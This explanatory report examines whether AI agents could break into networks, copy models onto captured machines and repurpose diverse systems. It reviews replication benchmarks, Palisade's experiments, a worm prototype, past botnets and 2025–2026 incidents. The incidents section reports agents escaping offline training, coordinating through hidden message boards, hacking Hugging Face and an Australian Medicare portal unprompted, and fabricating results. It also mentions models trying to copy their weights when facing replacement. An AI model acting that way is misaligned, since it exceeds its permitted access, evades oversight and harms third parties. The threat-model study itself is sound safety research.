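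RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of AI attackers should include active defenders, and researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks. Irregular's results hint at why including defenders could make a difference. The average score on challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the average score on evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra was therefore hardly better at evasion, even though it solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. These scores are averages over separate challenges, and they may predict behaviour in a full network as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% did.

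In the most optimistic result for defenders, Booz Allen's defensive methods cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in the company's own testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. A vendor's figure for its own product deserves some scepticism. If it is right, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed would succeed less than one time in twenty.

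That would be a serious obstacle for an AI that needs to get into one particular bank, but much less of one for an AI that could run on anyone's machines. If an agent made 20 independent attempts on different networks, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attempts might not be independent, though, since owners who caught the agent would have good reason to warn the others. After getting into a machine, the agent would still have to set up a working copy of a model there, which other experiments test separately.

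AISI's tests don't measure whether an agent can keep control of a network over the long term. A run on one of its ranges ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never has to keep its access after the owner changes the passwords, installs an update or replaces a server. It also doesn't have to keep anything working, because the testers supply the electricity and repair the range when it breaks, as they did when a fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An agent that can hold a network for fifteen hours of its own choosing would therefore get the same score whether or not it could hold one for a year.

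Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a working company, which could have made a takeover look either easier or harder than it would be in practice. It also had no cloud services, which Zorz notes most organisations now rely on. Old equipment would probably help an intruder gain access, since forgotten accounts and software without security updates give it more to try. But the same equipment could make the computers harder to repurpose afterwards. An agent might shut down an unlabelled program on an old server to make room for its own, and learn only later that the program ran the company's payroll.

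## Tests of AI agents copying models to other machines

An AI that breaks into a server gets little computing power from it until a model is running there. In tests on deliberately vulnerable servers, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control every time but produced a working copy of a model in only 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced a working copy in 81%.

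### The first benchmarks

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) splits self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there without people regaining control. Researchers tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each.

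These scores overstate how reliably the models succeed, because a model got ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Ten attempts would be of little use to an intruder whose first failure might alert the owner. But the scores may also understate what the models could do, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after identifying the setting as simulated.

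The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable server from a cloud company. They failed to get past a simulated identity check and struggled to set up agents that would keep running. AISI tested each part of self-replication separately. A model that can't do one necessary part probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do every part might still fail to combine them. AISI concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

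AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 families over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still weakest at installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

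*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five smaller tasks, such as starting a second process or copying a program into a neighbouring container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine). The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. But each container had only 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, so the tests did not involve copying a large model. The overall scores are also hard to interpret, because they reward speed and low resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five and came last.

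*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Xudong Pan and colleagues in which an agent copied a real model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and set up a working copy of itself in 70% of trials. It already had access to the second machine, so the experiment did not test whether it could break in.

### From full control to a working copy

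Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying in one experiment. In each run, the agent worked in one container and attacked another, which ran a website with a weakness the researchers had planted. They told the agent to take full control of the target and set up a working model on it, and did not intervene after that. They recorded eight milestones, four for gaining access and four for copying. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

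The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private. The models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 GB. The table shows how many runs of each Claude model reached the main milestones, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Runs | Full control | Weights in place | Model software started | Working copy |
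|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 (100%) | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 (100%) | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |

On these targets, the models' difficulties came after they had broken in. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights to the second machine. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and started the software that runs a model, but in 20 of 26 cases the copied model didn't answer properly. Opus 4.6 usually completed every stage. All three used the same harness, so the improvement came from the models. The samples are small, but the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be luck, since the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are roughly 8% to 31% and 65% to 90%.

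OpenAI's models were also able to take control of machines before they could produce working copies. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took full control in more than 90% of runs but never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, took control in 94% of runs and produced a copy in 33%.

The 6% for Opus 4 probably isn't a general measure of how hard the job was in 2025. Pan's agent, which ran on an older and generally weaker model, reached 70% once it had access, but it was copying a much smaller model and used a different harness. The difficulty of setting up a copy clearly depends a good deal on which model the agent has to install and what help it gets from its harness.

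Being able to check the result helps an agent set up a model. If the copy doesn't respond, the agent can read the error message and try something else. But an agent rewriting purchasing software gets no error message when it forgets an approval e-mail. In the Visual Basic study, Opus 4.6 fully preserved only one of 12 features. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare the percentages directly, but we would expect this contrast if general use is much easier than functional repurposing.

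Each run ended when the copy answered, so the experiment did not test whether the copy would survive a restart or how long an owner would tolerate an unexplained program using expensive hardware. It therefore covers the third ability in RepliBench but provides almost no evidence about the fourth, keeping the copy running.

### Open-weight models that copied themselves

The Qwen models in the study copied their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B took full control in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and produced a working copy of itself in 19% (9 of 47). The corresponding figures for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that fits on one data-centre GPU, were 58% and 33%. Its success rate matches GPT-5.4's, but it had a smaller file to copy and used a different harness, so the two models aren't necessarily equally capable.

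Models improved quickly on this task too. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy in 25 runs, while its successor, which has the same number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), produced one in 4 of 31 runs.

With these models, the harness accounted for much of the gap between gaining access and producing a working copy. The researchers had one agent break in and then start a second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of room for its notes and instructions. Qwen3.5-122B took full control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Every time the weights reached the target, the copy worked. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to agents running out of room or transfers taking too long, and think better harnesses would help. If they are right, some of this gap could close without any improvement in the models.

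The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from machines that an agent had already set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand, though a copy that could retry would have a better chance.

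In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies. The chain began on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The team stopped it while the last copy was still working. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The three targets had different weaknesses, so the agent had to break into each one differently. But all four machines ran Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and had one of two closely related types of data-centre GPU, so the agent found nearly the same setup each time it got in. The chain is therefore good evidence about spreading between rented servers, which are standardised anyway, but poor evidence about spreading between diverse systems.

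The targets were easy in other ways. The researchers gave the agent the target's name, so it didn't have to find one. Each website had a single simple weakness and no defences behind it, and the route from that weakness to full control was shorter than on most real servers. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside a laboratory to be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

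### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also published a simulator that estimates how fast copies would multiply. Based on the results for Opus, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

A rough calculation gives about the same number. In the experiments, copying took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. Twelve hours is 16 rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,000.

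The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, all as weak as the ones in the laboratory. It also assumes that copies never have to search for a server and that owners never disconnect one. Relaxing any of these assumptions would lower the total, so 13,000 is an upper bound for an agent with those success rates and times. At the same growth rate, there would be about 170 million copies after another twelve hours, each with its own GPU server, but the assumption of unlimited targets would become unrealistic well before then.

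The Opus figure also doesn't apply to later rounds, because Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen would carry out the next round of break-ins, and it succeeded 19% of the time. At that rate, 16 rounds would produce 1.19¹⁶, or about 16 copies. To get close to 13,000, Opus would need its own weights and enough hardware at every target to run them.

### What outside experts made of it

Outside experts mostly accepted Palisade's results but doubted that they meant much for real networks yet. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer of a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, though as far as he knew nobody had yet done this with a local language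 model outside a laboratory.

Language models are most likely to have learned familiar steps, so the familiarity of these steps is little reassurance that agents would find them difficult.

The size of the files is a better objection. Moving 119 GB takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Experts told Live Science that so much traffic would look suspicious on a monitored company network. That is surely true of an accountant's office, but organisations with suitable GPUs often work with AI, and Air and colleagues point out that such organisations routinely move large model files. They also cite a 2024 report that found companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That report covered ordinary intrusions, and companies may well detect an agent sooner if it keeps a costly GPU busy.

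Watkins also thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present, because it needs too much hardware. He was more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. A criminal can choose a small open-weight model for convenience, but an AI that wants to preserve itself would have to move its own weights, however large they are. An AI that cared only about completing a task might settle for somebody else's model.

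The agents in Palisade's experiments copied models because the researchers told them to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models tried to copy their weights, typically after learning that their developers planned to replace or retrain them.

### A worm on mixed machines

A month after Palisade's study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a prototype worm that had to deal with much more variety. The researchers, from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, built it around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. In each of 15 runs, they released it for seven days in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines (Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices). They have kept the worm private and left many details out of the paper.

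On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Some copies were seventh-generation. Guan and colleagues say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the percentage of correctly identified weaknesses that it exploited (23.1 of 31.3).

The worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled, but a copy did not have to include a model, so this figure doesn't measure how often access led to a running model. The worm installed the model on captured machines that had a GPU. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent queries to a captured GPU machine and acted on the responses. A small connected device gave the worm another place to attack from but added no computing power for the model.

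This is a clever way to handle diverse machines, because the agent software is small and can run on many kinds of machine, while the model needs only a few machines of a fairly standard kind. But the worm then depends on those few. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop it, which is true once it has captured several machines with GPUs. But if defenders disconnected all of the GPU machines, the other copies would have no model to direct them.

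A harness built by people did much of the adapting. Small models know less about particular systems than large ones do, so the researchers designed the harness to supply relevant technical information when the model needed it. They argue that small models already reason well enough, and that earlier tests underrated them because the models lacked this information. An AI spreading on its own initiative would have to bring a similar harness or write one.

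The worm also read public notices about three weaknesses that were disclosed after the model's training ended, and exploited them. So an agent doesn't need to have learned about a system in training if the relevant facts have been published, but this doesn't extend to unpublished information such as a bank's private rules.

Guan and colleagues gave every machine a common weakness, and a real network might have far fewer weaknesses. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, to make it less useful to criminals. A well-monitored company might have caught it long before the seven days were up.

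### Nine kinds of hardware

The most direct test of whether different hardware stops an agent from setting up a model came in October, in Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Leading models need data centres, so Zhou and Freeman looked at much smaller ones. In work at Anthropic, they found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a small circuit board for robotics as examples, and says the agent, Qwen3.5-9B, was installing a different model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B.

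A model this small could do it, which suggests that differences in hardware are a modest obstacle to general use if the machine has enough memory. Google's experience with Arm processors also suggested this. But getting a model running once on each type of hardware doesn't show that it can be done reliably. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84%.

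Later copies evidently learned from the notes, so varied hardware is less of an obstacle to an AI with many copies. The benefit is greatest for devices that exist in the millions and smallest for one-of-a-kind systems.

Zhou and Freeman also tested a complete cycle of copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

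Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he complained that the researchers' own software started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. These are fair objections to treating the result as a break-in or as a sign of what an AI would choose to do. They matter less to whether an agent can set up a model once it has access. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

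Another limitation gives a stronger reason to doubt the term "self-replicating". The simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. It installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices. Those copies could not have taken over GLM-5.2's job, much as a copy of Qwen could not have done the work of Opus 4.6.

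Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They also showed that weak devices can share the work of running a model. They split a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android television boxes, each costing about $55 and having too little memory to run it alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take 43 minutes to write. Zhou and Freeman expect that a worm on such devices might need days to double in number. The number of copies doubled in less than an hour in Palisade's simulation, where every target had data-centre GPUs.

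## What past worms and botnets show about diverse machines

People have released self-spreading programs onto real networks since the 1980s, and the results give some idea of how well differences between machines protected them. But machines with unusual processors often had unusual owners and software too, so it can be hard to tell which difference kept them from being infected.

### The Morris worm

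On 2 November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, it infected only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running variants of one version of the Unix operating system. Morris had prepared a version of the worm for each type of machine, and it tried both on every machine it reached.

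In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe how they and others at MIT analyzed the worm. One of their lessons was "Diversity is good". The worm attacked the most widespread operating system and the two most popular types of machine, yet most computers on the network were never in danger. A contact at NASA thought the worm's attacks on gateways, the machines that link networks, must have failed at MIT because the gateways there ran MIT's own software instead of Unix.

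Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) puts the number at up to 6,000, but Eichin and Rochlis trace that figure to a guess. MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Some reporters then applied the 10% to all 60,000.

The worm also disrupted owners of other kinds of machine. Administrators closed the links between the military and research networks for almost a day, and some e-mail arrived twenty hours late. Staff at one MIT laboratory switched off part of the network to stop the worm. When people whose machines didn't run Unix complained, the staff reconnected that part and unplugged the Unix machines instead.

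The worm also had a faulty check for existing copies of itself, so copies piled up on the same machine and slowed it until somebody noticed. Experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but GAO thought a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

### The monoculture debate

Fifteen years later, most personal computers ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) cited an estimate that it had 94% of the American consumer market, and compared this to a monoculture, a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They argued that recent worms had spread fast because they "did not have to guess much" about the next computer. Backup machines don't help against such a worm if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half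 the computers in a government or a critical industry. Their publisher, a trade association, had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

In a simple model, each captured machine attacks *k* others at random before somebody cleans it up, and a share *f* of all machines is vulnerable. Each captured machine then captures *kf* more on average, and the outbreak grows at first if *kf* is greater than 1. If *k* is 20, cutting *f* from 94% to the 50% limit reduces the average from 18.8 new captures to 10, so the worm still spreads very quickly. Stopping it would require *f* to fall below 5%, which means more than twenty incompatible systems, all about equally common. The main benefit of the 50% limit is that half the machines would keep working, unless the worm can attack both halves.

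Diversity also costs money. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out in *Monoculture*, a published exchange (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), that companies standardise their computers to make them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company with several systems would have to write its own applications separately for each. Similarly, airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design fault grounding one type.

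Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report but later had doubts. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that experts looking after one system may protect it better than less expert staff can protect two. A mixed network can even be easier to enter, because an intruder can start with whichever system is weakest. This matters more to an intruder that wants a way into one particular company than to one that wants to control every machine there.

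Schneier also thought the farming comparison made computers sound too similar. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. The rest had different settings, updates, antivirus programs and network protections. Differences between two Windows computers may therefore affect a worm's success more than their shared operating system does.

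Systems that look different also often share parts. Schneier's example is the common protocols that computers need to communicate. They also share software. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity, exposed products from many companies that otherwise had little in common. Counting brands or processors can therefore overstate how much variety an intruder would face.

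### Mirai

The Mirai botnet of 2016 is the best-documented case of a program spreading across varied hardware. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity, based on its distinctive traffic to 4.7 million unused internet addresses and over 1,000 samples of the program. Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders, home routers and printers from dozens of manufacturers. It reached about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, then settled at 200,000 to 300,000, apart from a brief peak of 600,000 in late November.

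Mirai's creators dealt with the variety of processors by building a version for each type. The three most common types accounted for 74% of the malware samples. Producing another version of a small, simple program takes little work, and Google similarly found that most of its own programs needed only minor changes to run on Arm processors. Many manufacturers also shipped their devices with obvious passwords that the owners never changed, so Mirai could infect cameras and routers in nearly the same way.

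Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's reach partly to its creators' insight that simple behaviour would let it infect "many heterogeneous devices". Each device had to do little more than look for others and send traffic when told to. The creators used the botnet mainly for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that real users can't get through. The researchers counted more than 15,000 of these attacks. One of the first exceeded 600 gigabits per second, although the devices sending the traffic were among the least powerful on the internet.

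The devices were not good for much else. Most of them sent under 250 bytes per second when searching for new victims, while computers infected by the Slammer worm of 2003 sent about 6,000 times as much. The estimate for Mirai is probably too low, because its devices also paused to do other things, but a cheap camera is clearly unsuited to running a language model. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that later botnets might use routers for advertising fraud, storage devices for mining bitcoin, or cameras for extortion, though only the last of these depends on what the device was made to do.

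Mirai's operators also had trouble keeping control of the devices they infected. Restarting a device removed the program, though the device could be infected again. After the code became public, rival groups made their own versions, which competed for the same devices. Infections peaked at 600,000 when one group began exploiting a different weakness in home routers, but this caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon repaired its customers' routers. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. On one Colombian company's network, the number had fallen by 98.5%.

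### Larger and longer-lived botnets

Botnets have grown since then. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly recorders, cameras and routers. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), some of the botnets' attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly 50 times the early Mirai attack. The operators sold access to other criminals, who also used the devices for denial-of-service attacks.

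In November, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports Google's conclusion that the manufacturer had put the malicious software on the boxes before selling them. XCPE's size is therefore weak evidence of how easily an intruder could have broken into them. How the operators used the boxes is more relevant. They rented out the boxes' internet connections to customers who wanted to hide where their traffic came from, and used the boxes for advertising fraud. Experts expected the takedown to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines. Someone who only wants a device's internet connection doesn't need to know how the rest of the device works.

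Counts of internet addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size because internet providers often give a device a new address. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, about 92 times its peak number of devices. Authorities disrupted another botnet, Sality, on 31 August 2026. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) links it to more than 11 million addresses but gives its peak size as up to one million machines.

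The Sality botnet lasted 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes this to its design, in which infected machines contacted each other directly, so the authorities had no central server to seize. Sality shows that an intruder can keep general use of other people's computers for decades. But the owners did nearly all the upkeep and connected new machines, some of which became infected.

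### Mining on other people's computers

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is almost purely general use. With many cryptocurrencies, people earn new coins by running large numbers of repetitive calculations. An intruder who installs a mining program on someone else's computer collects the coins while the owner pays for the power. The program needs a processor and a connection, and it doesn't matter whether the computer belongs to a university or a dentist.

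In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet that had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers and mined cryptocurrency worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million for its operators. That is only $5 to $7 per computer, so the operation was worthwhile only because each additional machine cost almost nothing to exploit. About a week later, another security company, Radiflow, reported that intruders had reached the control network of a European water utility and mined cryptocurrency on computers that helped run the water system.

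Cryptocurrency mining suits varied and unreliable machines better than running an AI model does. Mining divides into small independent calculations, so a slow computer still helps a little and losing one does little harm. A language model is harder to spread across slow machines, and the AI-driven worm prototype ran its model only on captured machines with a GPU. Half a million hijacked office computers are therefore much less useful to an AI than one might expect from their number.

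### Stuxnet and Triton

Attackers have worked very differently when they wanted to control what a machine did. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner spent three years analysing it and concluded that it was "aimed at one specific, unique target". It had two ways of attacking centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. One tried to raise the pressure inside them and the other tried to spin them too fast, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. Langner thought nobody could understand the operation without studying the office computers, the control system and the physical equipment together. The attackers had needed to understand all three as well.

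Stuxnet spread widely but did little harm to most of the computers it reached. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010. The code that spread the worm ran on ordinary Windows computers, which were much the same everywhere, while the sabotage code was built for one kind of installation. Falliere and colleagues estimated that the project may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. They thought the attackers would also have needed the target plant's design details and probably a copy of its control equipment for testing.

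The developers' time comes to between two and a half and five person-years, which is not much for a government. Learning what was inside a secret plant and testing the attack on real equipment probably cost more, but no public account gives the full cost of that work.

Stuxnet's effect is uncertain too. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought Stuxnet could have been the cause, but cautioned that this type of centrifuge often broke anyway. Frequent breakdowns would also have helped the attackers, since the operators could mistake sabotage for ordinary failures.

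In 2017, malware called Triton targeted the safety system of an oil and petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such systems are meant to shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. The malware worked on specific models of one manufacturer's product, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, and a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. American prosecutors later charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian research institute, alleging that he and others worked on attacking the plant from May to September 2017 (Fortune, 2022).

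The security company FireEye, which investigated the incident, concluded that the attackers had built and tested their tool before they reached the safety system. It noted that this required equipment and software that are not widely available. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers set off two emergency shutdowns, and FireEye thought the one it investigated was an accident. The attackers gave themselves away despite having months of access and a tool made for exactly that equipment. The FBI warned in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) that the institute was still active against energy companies.

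Both operations were sabotage, and lasting repurposing would presumably take even more preparation. But some of the preparation for these attacks reflected the attackers' goals. Stuxnet's developers had chosen a single plant and presumably wanted to avoid damaging others, so they had no reason to make it work at many plants.

### Why AI agents might change the pattern

Attackers have put millions of varied machines to general use, but they have usually had to prepare functional repurposing for one site at a time. The work needed to attack *n* sites is roughly *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the work of developing a method and *c* is the extra work for each site. For a mining botnet, *c* is close to zero, while for an operation like Stuxnet it makes up most of the total. If every new plant took as much development as Falliere and colleagues estimated for the first, 100 plants would need 250 to 500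 years of expert work.

Attacks on banks fall somewhere in between. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a gang, Carbanak, that had attacked up to 100 financial institutions. Its members watched how each bank's staff worked and then imitated them to move money out. Each theft took two to four months from the first infected computer. This was functional repurposing, and it scaled further than Stuxnet because the thieves, though they still had to study each bank, could use its ordinary procedures without understanding the software underneath.

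AI agents might make that study much cheaper. Geer wrote in the 2003 exchange that a worm spreads most easily when all machines are alike, because "no decision-making is required". Until recently, attackers needed scarce, expensive people to make difficult decisions, because self-copying programs couldn't make them. An agent can, to some extent, both copy itself and make such decisions. The worm prototype adapted to a network of mixed machines, and agents in laboratory tests learned to navigate unfamiliar industrial equipment in minutes. If an agent can learn a new site at low cost, *c* falls, and a rare system that was never worth a human expert's time may become worth attacking.

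How far *c* would fall is harder to say. Part of Carbanak's two to four months must have gone on waiting and watching, and an agent that reads faster would still have to wait for a bank's monthly activity to take place. An agent planning something like Triton would still have to get the right equipment to test on or risk using untested code on the live plant. Some of what Stuxnet's developers needed to know may not have been on any computer they could reach. Defenders can also use agents to find weak passwords and old software before an intruder does.

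This history can't settle whether AI agents could take over and repurpose diverse systems, because none of these worms could learn about a machine that its creators hadn't prepared for. The record also includes only the operations that somebody discovered, and botnets that overload websites are much easier to notice than a quiet change to one company's payments. Hardly anyone in it was trying to take over many different systems and keep them all working for a new purpose, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it can't be done. Criminals could make money from a hijacked camera's internet connection without caring what the camera was pointed at, and the governments behind the best-known industrial attacks wanted to break things.

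## Reported incidents involving AI agents on real systems

In 2026, AI companies and governments disclosed cases in which AI agents got into real computer systems without permission. Most of these agents were taking tests or doing research for their developers, and nobody had told them to attack outside systems. The agents did fairly little with the systems they got into.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

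In the first large case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people directed the AI agent. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

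The operators chose the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude sorted stolen data by value and set up ways for the operators to return. It also made things up, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic first wrote that the agents made thousands of requests per second, which some press reports repeated, but later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check its account.

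Spying requires access and a rough idea of which files matter, so the campaign is evidence that agents can navigate many organisations' networks. It provides little evidence about whether they could have operated the systems there.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in June 2026 without any human directing it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June.

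An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's health insurance system. The headline of Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, might suggest that the agent reached the insurance system itself. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency responsible that the agent had read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

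OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message.

### Hugging Face

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises from a collection called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

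Agents in OpenAI's training runs were supposed to work alone and offline, but from 12 May they left each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the test machines. In early July they overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July agents had started a new message board there. Some then looked outside OpenAI for answers to their exercises. They took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

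Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected its agents' activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. No person had directed the agents at any stage. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders of the July repair did not know what it meant.

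The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the right answers, but some had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that they also had to show they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grading program did not check how they had found the answers, but an expert on the public version could not have known that.

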